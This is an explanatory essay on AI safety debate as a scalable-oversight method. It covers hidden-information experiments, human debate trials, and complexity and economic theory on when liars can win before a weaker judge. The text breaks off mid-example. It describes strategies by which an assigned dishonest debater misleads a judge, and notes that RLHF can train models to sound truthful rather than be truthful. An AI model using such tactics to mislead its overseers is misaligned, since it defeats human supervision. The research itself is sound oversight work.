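# Debate experiments in which the debaters know more than the judge: using a knowledge gap in place of a capability gap

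## Debate and the difficulty of testing it

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people responsible for them. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the leading protocol of its kind in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, even though their paper proposes a replacement.

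*Scalable oversight* means supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to give a model reliable labels, rewards or critiques in a way that keeps working after the model reaches roughly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the overseer should use far fewer resources than the system does. An overseer who had to redo all the work would gain little from the system.

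The need comes from how developers train models now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever earns high ratings. This works for tasks that people can do themselves, and also for tasks that they can only recognise when done well. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip: few people could steer the robot through one, but anyone can see whether it landed. Other tasks are too hard for people either to do or to grade. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment, which a reader who does not understand the science has no good way to improve or correct. People may still rate such outputs, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot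 tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

### The rules

The original game has five parts.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
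5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick as winner "the agent who said the most useful true thing". During training, the verdict serves as the reward, and the system improves by playing against copies of itself, much as game-playing programs learned Go. After training, the system can stop at part 2 and give its answer without a debate because, if all has gone well, it has learned to open with answers that it could defend.

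In their worked example, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the user should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

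The judge never sees a full comparison of destinations, with beaches, temperatures and prices set side by side. The judge sees a single line of argument instead, which can replace that comparison only if both agents choose their strongest move at every step. Alice cannot change her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she would lose. The debate should not stop just because the judge feels confident, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska one statement later.

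Debate relies on the claim, made by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who says something false is easy to refute, and training should push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues do not claim to have proved this for human judges, and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. They say it could fail if the judge already believes the lie and refuses to give it up, or if the judge cannot follow the debate. In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, for example, the debaters would have to keep narrowing their disagreement until they reached a single step simple enough for the judge to check, and even that step might involve concepts the judge has never met.

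In most experiments, part 2 of the game is changed so that the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Many also leave out the training and use people or existing models as debaters.

### Why a direct test is hard

A direct test of the claim would need debaters who are better than the judge at the task, and an experimenter who has the right answer and can mark the judge's verdict. These requirements conflict, because if only the debaters can answer a question, nobody can say whether the judge got it right. In 2018, suitable debaters were scarce because AI systems were weaker than people at most things, particularly natural language. Stronger models have eased that shortage, but they don't make the judge's verdict easier to mark. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) still write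 that no current experiment, including their own, fully reproduces the situation debate is meant for.

The usual way round this is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and which Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. It uses a task at which a model could outperform non-experts but not experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written, and the experts check the results only at the end. In the illustration that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and clinicians then grade the result. The non-experts are in the position that everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that here the experts can catch the mistakes.

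Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used the answer keys of two existing tests in place of experts. One test, MMLU, consists of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, consists of reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had to answer the QuALITY questions within five minutes, although the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In both tests, participants chatted with an AI assistant that was often wrong, and there was no debate.

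| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the assistant together beat either one alone but fell well short of the experts. The experiment also shows how easily a sandwiching setup can fail. On each test, one of the five participants did far better unaided than the other four (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and also outscored the model. Bowman and colleagues dropped both from the results because a participant who does not need the model cannot serve as the non-expert. They acknowledge that this creates a selection effect.

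### Two kinds of gap

Experimenters have made the judge a non-expert relative to the debaters in two quite different ways. Bowman's slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* cover both when they give the debaters "some information or skill advantage over the judge". A courtroom illustrates the difference.

A *knowledge gap*, which papers usually call information asymmetry, exists when the debaters hold information that the judge has not seen. Suppose a juror must decide whether a contract she has never seen allowed a supplier to raise its prices. She has to work out what the whole document says from the lawyers' descriptions and the few lines they read out. If she could read the contract herself, she could answer the question in ten minutes.

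In a *capability gap*, or capability asymmetry, the debaters reason, search or argue better than the judge does from the same material. For example, a juror may have read the contract twice and still not follow how the pricing clause interacts with an exception in one schedule and a definition in another. He has all the text but needs someone to take him through the reasoning. He then has to decide whether that reasoning is sound, which he is bad at.

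Debate is meant for systems that would both know more than the judge and be more capable. A knowledge gap is much easier to arrange than a capability gap, and the 2018 paper proposed using one as a substitute. The most common arrangement since then is the *hidden-text design*, in which the debaters read a story and the judge sees only their arguments and some short quotations. Michael and colleagues describe their version as a variant of sandwiching. Whether someone counts as an expert depends only on whether they have read the story, so the experimenter can create as many non-experts as the budget allows.

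Researchers disagree about whether a knowledge gap is a fair substitute for a capability gap, and some of those with doubts have used it themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a large hidden-text experiment and noted that future models may surpass their human supervisors in ways other than having more information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect the gap between models and judges to eventually extend to logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that experiments should cover these too. Jiang and colleagues call information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry".

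The border between a knowledge gap and a capability gap is somewhat blurred. A layperson who judges a debate about nuclear fusion lacks facts as well as skill, although the experimenter has hidden nothing. Carro and colleagues count that kind of ignorance towards a capability gap. This seems the more useful classification, because no single document would turn the layperson into a physicist, whereas the juror without the contract could learn what the lawyers know by reading it.

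### What to compare a debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little by itself, because random guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time on average and the judge may already know some of the answers. Three comparisons recur in the experiments.

The *judge-alone baseline* is the judge's accuracy with the question and the possible answers but no help and no hidden material. It shows how much the judge already knew or could guess. This matters a lot when the judge is a language model, since its training data may include the test questions or the story behind them. Khan and colleagues call this condition the naive judge. Carro and colleagues measure the same thing by asking each judge for an answer just before the debate and again just after.

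The *full-access baseline* is the judge's accuracy when the experimenter gives the judge the hidden material. For the juror without the contract, it is her accuracy after reading it. This baseline is a reasonable upper limit on that judge's accuracy after a debate about the material. It can be below 100%, since a judge who has all the material can still misread it.

*Consultancy* replaces the two debaters with one adviser, who argues for a single answer and takes questions from the judge before the judge decides. Michael and colleagues introduced it, and in their version the consultant is randomly assigned either the right or the wrong answer to defend. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much argument per round as in a debate, which leaves the missing opponent as the difference being tested. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a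 human rater facing one persuasive source that cannot be trusted. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person is usually deciding whether to accept one model's answer. However, an ordinary chatbot is not assigned the wrong answer half the time, and several later papers object that consultancy with assigned answers is too easy for debate to beat.

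The two baselines also give a scale for reading the debate result:

share of the gap closed = (debate accuracy − judge-alone accuracy) / (full-access accuracy − judge-alone accuracy)

In an invented example, a judge scores 50% alone, 90% with the full text and 80% after a debate. The debate has closed 30 of the 40 points, a share of 0.75. If consultancy brings the same judge to 70%, its share is 0.5, and the opponent's presence accounts for the difference. A debate that leaves the judge at 46% has a share of −0.1, meaning it made the judge less accurate. The measure becomes unreliable when the two baselines are close together. If the judge scores 85% alone and 90% with the text, a two-point change in the debate result moves the share by 0.4. Research on training strong models with labels from weak ones uses a fraction of the same form, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025)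 calls "performance gap recovered" and credits to Burns and colleagues.

The formula fails when the gap is purely one of capability. The juror who cannot follow the contract already has full access to it, so his full-access accuracy is the same as his judge-alone accuracy and the denominator is zero. Kenton and colleagues could run their full-access condition only on the tasks that had an article to hide. For other tasks, an expert or an answer key has to supply the top of the scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for instance, used programming problems and grid puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and a program checked the solution by running test cases or comparing grids.

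The substitution changes what it means to close a given share of the gap. The figures from Bowman and colleagues include both kinds of ceiling. With the expert estimates as the ceiling, chatting with the assistant closed about 63% of the gap on timed QuALITY and about 55% on MMLU. The QuALITY ceiling comes from people who had time to read the story, so it is close to a full-access baseline, and the remaining 37% is roughly what participants lost by relying on the assistant instead of reading. The MMLU ceiling of 90% is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. More reading time would not have brought the participants to that level, so the remaining 45% reflects both the method's faults and the participants' own limits.

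## Hidden images: the first experiments

Irving and colleagues proposed the knowledge gap in a few sentences of their 2018 paper. Because so few systems could outdo a human judge, they suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can reveal. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

Machines also could not yet debate in natural language, and even scoring the output of dialogue systems was difficult. The first machine debates therefore used images, where a debater can make a point by showing part of the picture. Something was hidden from the judge because AI systems in general were weak, and it was a picture rather than a document because of the weakness of language models in particular.

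The substitution depends on limiting how much the debaters can reveal. If they could pass on everything they saw, an honest debater would show the judge the whole image and nobody would need a debate. The limit stands in for the judge's inability, in the situation the experiment imitates, to take in the whole case however long the debaters talk. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues explain that the full image represents more information than any person could handle, while each revealed pixel represents one point in a discussion.

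Hiding material from the judge would have been useful even if strong systems had been available. Some questions involve more material than anyone can look through. One is whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory about the early universe, and another is which article about cats is the best on the internet. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to handle such questions by revealing small pieces as they argued, and they regarded their image experiment as an extreme case in which each piece was a single pixel. The comparison is a bit generous, since a judge with a huge photograph could still ask to see any part of it.

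### A digit seen through a few pixels

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on black. It had four steps.

1. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, an ordinary image-recognition network, to name a digit from a handful of non-black pixels picked at random. One judge learned from six pixels and another from four. Neither learned anything further once the debates began.
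2. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both named their digit at the start.
3. The debaters took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge had six (or four). They could not misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show.
4. The judge scored the two named digits on the revealed pixels, and the higher score won.

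Suppose the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would also fit a 6. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

A program chose the debaters' moves without any training, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing software that tries out many continuations and favours the moves that tend to turn out well. It ran 10,000 trials per move and consulted the judge at the end of each one, so it could test how the judge would react to a set of pixels before showing them. Irving and colleagues wanted to approximate the best possible play on both sides because the claim they were testing is about who wins when nobody makes mistakes. They also held the honest side to a strict standard, playing separate games for all nine wrong digits for each image and counting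 the image as a win for the liar if any of the lies succeeded.

The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is likely to contain more convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie, so pixels chosen half by an honest debater and half by a liar can still be much better than random ones.

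In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit. The judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar won if that pick was wrong.

| Pixels | Random pixels: judge correct | First to move | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
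| 6 | 59.4% | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference, especially when the judge saw few pixels. With four pixels, debate without commitment improved on random pixels by 11.5 points, and commitment added another 25.5. An uncommitted liar can change the story. If the honest debater reveals a pixel that rules out a 6, the liar can switch to arguing for an 8, so the honest debater's two or three pixels have to rule out all nine wrong digits. If the liar has committed to a digit, the honest debater can use every pixel to rule out that one. The same rule stopped Alice from switching to Hawaii in the vacation debate. Irving and colleagues take the result to illustrate why short debates can work, because naming the claim in advance reduces how much the argument has to cover.

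Moving second helped both sides, since the second player can respond to what the first has shown. The advantage was much smaller with commitment.

Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The lying debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is black pixels where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest debater could not reveal them.

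A more serious weakness is that the only comparison was with random pixels. Carefully chosen pixels should beat random ones even without an opponent, so the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% combines the effect of choosing pixels well with the effect of debate. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds the missing comparison with a single adviser. It divides each image into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four, and replaces the tree search with an exact calculation of the best moves. The adviser picks whichever digit and four cells will make the judge most confident. In the debate version, one agent names a digit and a second agent reveals half of the four cells, trying to lower the judge's confidence in that digit. The main measure is how often the named digit is correct.

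With a judge trained only on random cells, the single-adviser version named the right handwritten digit 90.4% of the time and the debate version 95.3%, according to the appendix of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*. The judge alone got 60.6% from four random cells. Adding an opponent also helped on the other five sets of images in the rerun, by roughly 7 to 23 points. But averaging the judge's scores over every possible choice of four cells, which involves no strategic choice, does nearly as well as debate. It gives 93.5% on the digits, and debate never beat it by more than 2.9 points on any of the six sets.

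Debate's lead over the adviser also disappeared when the judge was trained on the cells that each method actually produced and could see which digit the agent had named. On the digits, the adviser then reached 94.4% and the best debate version 94.1%. According to the rerun, the opponent had mainly been protecting an inexperienced judge from rare, misleading sets of cells, which a judge can learn to handle with the right training.

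The rerun weakens the 2018 result as evidence for debate, though its finding may not carry over to other hidden material. Averaging over random cells works because a random part of a handwritten digit usually points towards the right digit, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot. The rerun also raises the possibility that arguments are most useful to a judge who lacks computing power, because a judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the evidence alone. If so, a game about hidden pixels is a poor test of the benefits of arguing.

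### Cat or dog

The digit debaters only pointed to pixels and never argued. To add argument, Irving and colleagues built a website where three people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank background. The debaters can say anything they like, true or false, and draw rectangles to show the judge where they are looking. Each may reveal one pixel per game, and that pixel is guaranteed to be real. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, because two people who chose their own sides might both tell the truth.

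In their example, Alice honestly says the photograph shows a cat and the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog. He cannot admit there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain those spots too, and each new explanation has to fit the earlier ones. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel for which Bob has no plausible excuse, and Alice reveals it.

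Although each debater can reveal only one pixel, the judge can learn about many more. Alice can announce the colour of any pixel in the photograph. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect agreeing with her. Irving and colleagues conclude that the only real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it.

That argument works best for disputes about plain facts such as colour. A pixel can prove that a spot is white, but not that the white is a whisker rather than light falling on dark fur. If the debaters disagree about that, the judge has to reason about the surrounding picture or already know something about cats, so even this simple game requires some ability from the judge as well as information.

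People at OpenAI played the game informally, and the honest debater usually won. They normally limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because it takes effort to invent a detailed and consistent lie. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments for later. They also mentioned a text version, in which the debaters read a Wikipedia page that the judge cannot see and may reveal one word of it. Later hidden-text experiments used a similar design but allowed quotations instead of a single word.

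### People in place of machine debaters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) turned the three-person game into a research proposal. Much of the uncertainty about debate concerns the judge. A good judge might use the debaters' arguments to overcome a bias, while a poor one might accept whichever argument fits the bias. Irving and Askell proposed having people play all three roles, so that researchers could study this without waiting for machines that can argue. They compared this to "Wizard of Oz" studies of computer interfaces, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that in their experiments everyone would know the machine's part was played by a person.

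This design uses human debaters in place of machines and gives them information the judge lacks in place of superior ability.

The experiments would ask whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is an honest one. Irving and Askell stress the word "winning". If the experimenter picks debaters at random, the honest side may win only because the liars are bad at lying, and practice might reverse the result. They list nine requirements for a good test task, the last two of them desirable but not essential:

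1. The experimenter knows the true answer.
2. False answers are plausible, and the judge does not know the answer in advance.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise it would be enough to ask the judge directly.
4. A full proof of the answer would not fit within the length limit, so that the debaters have to respond to each other.
5. The judge can check some facts.
6. Nothing such as tone of voice, eye contact or hesitation gives the liar away.
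7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically meaningful results.
8. The task tests a known human bias.
9. The task resembles something people would want AI to do, for example in science or ethics.

Without the third requirement, the setup would not test debate, but the requirement is loosely worded. A debater may "know more" because the judge cannot see a photograph or because the judge never studied physics. The first is a knowledge gap and the second is mostly a capability gap, but Irving and Askell discuss an example of each as though the examples differed mainly in realism.

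They illustrate the fifth requirement with a coin flip, an example that also appears in the 2018 paper. Both debaters see how the coin lands and the judge does not. One says heads and the other says tails. If nobody reveals the coin, the liar can match anything the honest debater offers, and the judge can only guess. A debate that relies on a knowledge gap therefore needs some way for part of the hidden material to reach the judge intact. In the image games, the guaranteed pixel served this purpose.

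A judge may be able to do without such a guarantee if the hidden material is rich enough for lies to contradict each other. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models argued about an image before a language model that saw none of it and had only their descriptions and arguments. The judge was right about 59 to 61% of the time after a debate, depending on the debater, compared with 47 to 60% after hearing from one adviser. This is not quite a counterexample to the coin flip, because an image, unlike a coin, has many details that have to agree. The debaters also defended answers they had reached themselves, so the one who was wrong had made a mistake rather than been told to lie.

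The cat-or-dog game does well on the early requirements in the list, since only the debaters can see the answer and new photographs are easy to find. It does badly on the sixth because the judge can ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for someone describing a real photograph and very hard for someone making one up, but it might not be hard for a machine. Irving and Askell therefore could not tell whether the honest side's usual success meant anything for AI, and they were wary of running a full version without more careful design.

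Their more realistic proposal was to have two experts debate a question from their own field before a layperson. The field could be law, physics, football or local customs, as long as the judge did not know it. They tried this informally at OpenAI with questions from theoretical computer science. The debaters could point the judge to a short excerpt from a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question.

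One debate was about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters produced a transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, so that other laypeople could judge it later without seeing anyone's face. The liar won, and even the layperson who had been present chose the wrong side, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it, though that would have been easy.

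A failure like this is much less likely in the image games, where everyone understands what "cat or dog?" means. The judge of the expert debate didn't understand the question well enough, which is a more basic problem than lacking a fact from a hidden source, and access to more of Wikipedia might not have helped. This was only one informal debate, but it shows a kind of failure that experimenters could miss if they test only questions the judge already understands.

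In a second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge interrupt with questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of determining whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters believed that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. One had to claim that a fast method exists. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and was otherwise allowed to lie.

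The liar described a method that repeatedly shifts a little weight from one state of the computer to another. When the honest debater asked for the exact rule, the liar said that each step subtracts an amount from one state's amplitude, a number whose square gives the state's probability, and adds the same amount to the other's. The honest debater then quoted the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to one, and pointed out that the squared amplitudes no longer did under the liar's rule. The liar replied that the method rescales the numbers after each step, and the honest debater answered that the requirement also has to hold before the rescaling.

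This time every judge picked the honest debater, including several who only read the transcript. The quotation mattered because it was the only part of the honest debater's case that the judges did not have to take on trust, but they still had to see for themselves why it contradicted the liar's rule. Irving and Askell warn against treating the transcript as real data.

They also expected expert debates to be biased towards the honest side, because experts outside fields such as law and politics have little practice in building a false but consistent story. Honest debaters may therefore win because their opponents lie poorly. Partly for this reason, they thought it might be safer to compare debate formats than to trust any single success rate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI took up the research in the second half of 2019, looking for ways for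 people to get correct answers from experts in fields they did not know themselves.

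## What theory says about a judge who knows less and a judge who reasons less

A mathematical model of debate has to specify exactly what the judge lacks, which experimenters can leave vague. Computer scientists have mostly modelled a judge who can look at anything but has time to examine very little. Economists and some AI researchers have modelled a judge who is missing facts. These two judges seem to correspond to a capability gap and a knowledge gap, respectively, but the same kind of debate can often help both.

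### A judge with little time

The best-known theoretical result about debate comes from the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in *polynomial time*. This means its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, which is a common rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters have no private information, since the judge sees the question and everything they say, but they have unlimited computing power and can do far more with that information.

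Working alone, the judge can settle the problems in the class P, which are those that a program can solve in polynomial time. An adviser who supplies proofs extends this to the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly, much as it is easier to check a finished sudoku than to solve one. With two debaters taking turns, the judge can settle any statement of the form

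∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q. The claim that White can force a win in chess has the same structure. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems of this form are exactly those in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is a textbook theorem, so the proof that debate reaches PSPACE is only two lines long.

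Some problems in PSPACE would take any known program an astronomically long time. Irving and colleagues list finding perfect play in a turn-limited version of Go and computing the state of a simulated physical system after exponentially many steps. Another example is counting the primes up to some huge number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half, and Bob says which half she got wrong. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

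Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy, because they do not expect any practical learning system to solve everything in PSPACE. The proof also assumes perfect play, and the halving method for simulations works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise a dishonest Alice could pick the random events so that every step looked plausible but the final result was extremely improbable.

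Polynomial time can still be much more time than a person has. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how much a judge has to read. For a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits, the *debate query complexity* is the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that the judge must inspect for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be very long, since only the bits the judge inspects count.

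They prove that the judge needs only about log n bits, up to a constant factor, for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge some prepared advice for each input length.) The proof relies on a method called cross-examination:

1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down every intermediate result.
2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs.
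3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, looks up that step and its two inputs, and checks it.

If the computation has s elementary steps, pointing to one takes log₂ s bits and checking it takes three more. Cross-examination also works for judging the debate. If judging would take a long program, Alice can write out a run of the program and Bob can challenge one step, which extends the result to all of PSPACE.

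The judge can't do much better than this. If a judge inspects ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already seen, there are fewer than 2^ℓ bits the judge could possibly inspect. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ has to be at least log₂ n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum, and their own formula gives about 43 for a computation with a trillion steps, though that is still tiny compared with a million.

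The proof assumes that the judge knows the structure of the computation, including which two inputs belong to the step that Bob challenges and which operation should combine them.

### A judge who lacks facts

Economists studied judges who know less than the parties trying to persuade them long before anyone proposed AI debate. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, interested parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want.

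A judge who lacks a fact but knows that a debater could reveal it can learn from the debater's silence. Suppose a used-car seller can choose whether to show the buyer the car's service record. A buyer who knows the record exists will assume that a seller who withholds it has a bad one. Sellers with good records therefore show them, which makes silence look worse, so sellers with mediocre records show theirs too. In the end, only sellers with the worst records gain nothing by showing them, and the buyer has learned everything from a single biased source. A buyer who has never heard of service records learns only what the seller chooses to mention.

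Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not always make up for a buyer's lack of knowledge and sophistication, but that it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the reasoning in *Competition in Persuasion*: if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, then all of it comes out. In a debate, whichever answer is right, one debater gains by proving it.

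Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that rivalry may not be enough to bring out all the information. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of customers, and if both publish their results, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its rival sells to 40%, so neither publishes. If each company could publish results about the other's drug, each would want to do so, and customers could learn everything. Hidden-text experiments normally allow this kind of disclosure, because either debater can quote the line that hurts the other.

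The receiver in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model can process any amount of information at no cost, so nobody can bury an awkward fact under useless ones. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, add a limit on how much the debaters may reveal. Their *feature debate* generalises the pixel game with handwritten digits:

- A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters see all of them. The judge sees none but knows how probable each possible world is.
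- The question asks for the value of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1. The debaters answer a₁ and a₂.
- The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N.
- The judge works out f̂, the expected value of f given the 2N revealed features.
- Debater 1 scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and debater 2 scores the negative of that, so the answer closer to the judge's estimate wins.

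Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the features, reasoning that the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. They call a debate truth-promoting if every optimal way of playing it leads to the correct answer.

If the question depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 relevant features, this guarantee no longer holds, and the error can be as large as possible.

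Suppose a claim is true if ten conditions all hold and false otherwise. As far as the judge knows, each condition is as likely to hold as not, and each debater may reveal five facts. In fact all ten conditions hold. The honest debater reveals that five of them do, and the dishonest debater reveals five irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other five conditions, so she gives the claim a 1 in 32 chance of being true, and the dishonest debater wins. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

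They describe two other kinds of difficult question. In the first, the question is whether an odd number of conditions hold. The judge's estimate stays at one half until she has seen every condition, and either debater can keep it there by withholding some. In the second, a liar raises problems that look fatal, and the honest debater needs one or more moves to explain each one away. If there are enough problems, the honest debater runs out of moves.

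Short debates do better when the features are separate pieces of evidence for or against an answer. Their effects on the judge's belief, measured in log-odds, then add up, so each debater does best by revealing the strongest evidence first. The judge's remaining error is then the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

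### Showing facts and making claims

Many of these failures come from the rule that a debater can only reveal facts. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) work out how much harm that rule does in a very small example. There are five expert reports, one for each weekday, and each favours one of two television channels. A listener wants to choose the channel that most of the reports favour. Two debaters have read all five, and each wants a particular channel to win. They cannot lie and may only reveal reports in their own favour, and the listener has time to hear just two reports. The reports can come out in 32 possible combinations. The listener decides in advance which arguments will win.

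If one debater presents both reports, the best possible rule gives the wrong result in four of the 32 cases. The debater wins by showing two reports from Monday to Wednesday, or by showing both Thursday's and Friday's. Anyone with three favourable reports must have such a pair. Unfortunately, so does a debater with only two favourable reports if they happen to fall in the same group, and this accounts for the four mistakes. If both debaters present one report at the same time, the minimum is five mistakes. If one debater speaks and the other replies, it falls to three, with a rule such as this:

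| First debater shows | Second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The rule is better because the listener also learns something when a debater fails to give the required reply. If the first debater shows Monday's report and the second replies with Thursday's, the listener can infer that Tuesday's favours the first debater. Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people follow a similar logic in ordinary arguments. When they asked 58 students how best to answer Tuesday's report, about 69% chose Wednesday's over Thursday's, although the two are equally informative.

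The mistakes disappear if debaters can make claims as well as show reports. The first debater names three reports that she claims favour her channel, without showing any. The second debater wins only by showing that one of the three does not. The first debater can therefore name three reports safely only if she has three favourable ones, and the listener never needs to see more than one report. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this only in a comment, since their paper is about arguments and counterarguments. The same idea underlies counting primes by halving, where one side commits to a claim and the other picks the place to check. Kovařík and Carey also expect debate to depend on such claims and commitments, which their model leaves out.

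### One ledger and three judges

Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries. Revealing ten entries each would achieve little, because the total depends on all of them. Instead, they can do the following:

1. Alice claims that the total is 70,100. Bob says, correctly, that it is 70,000.
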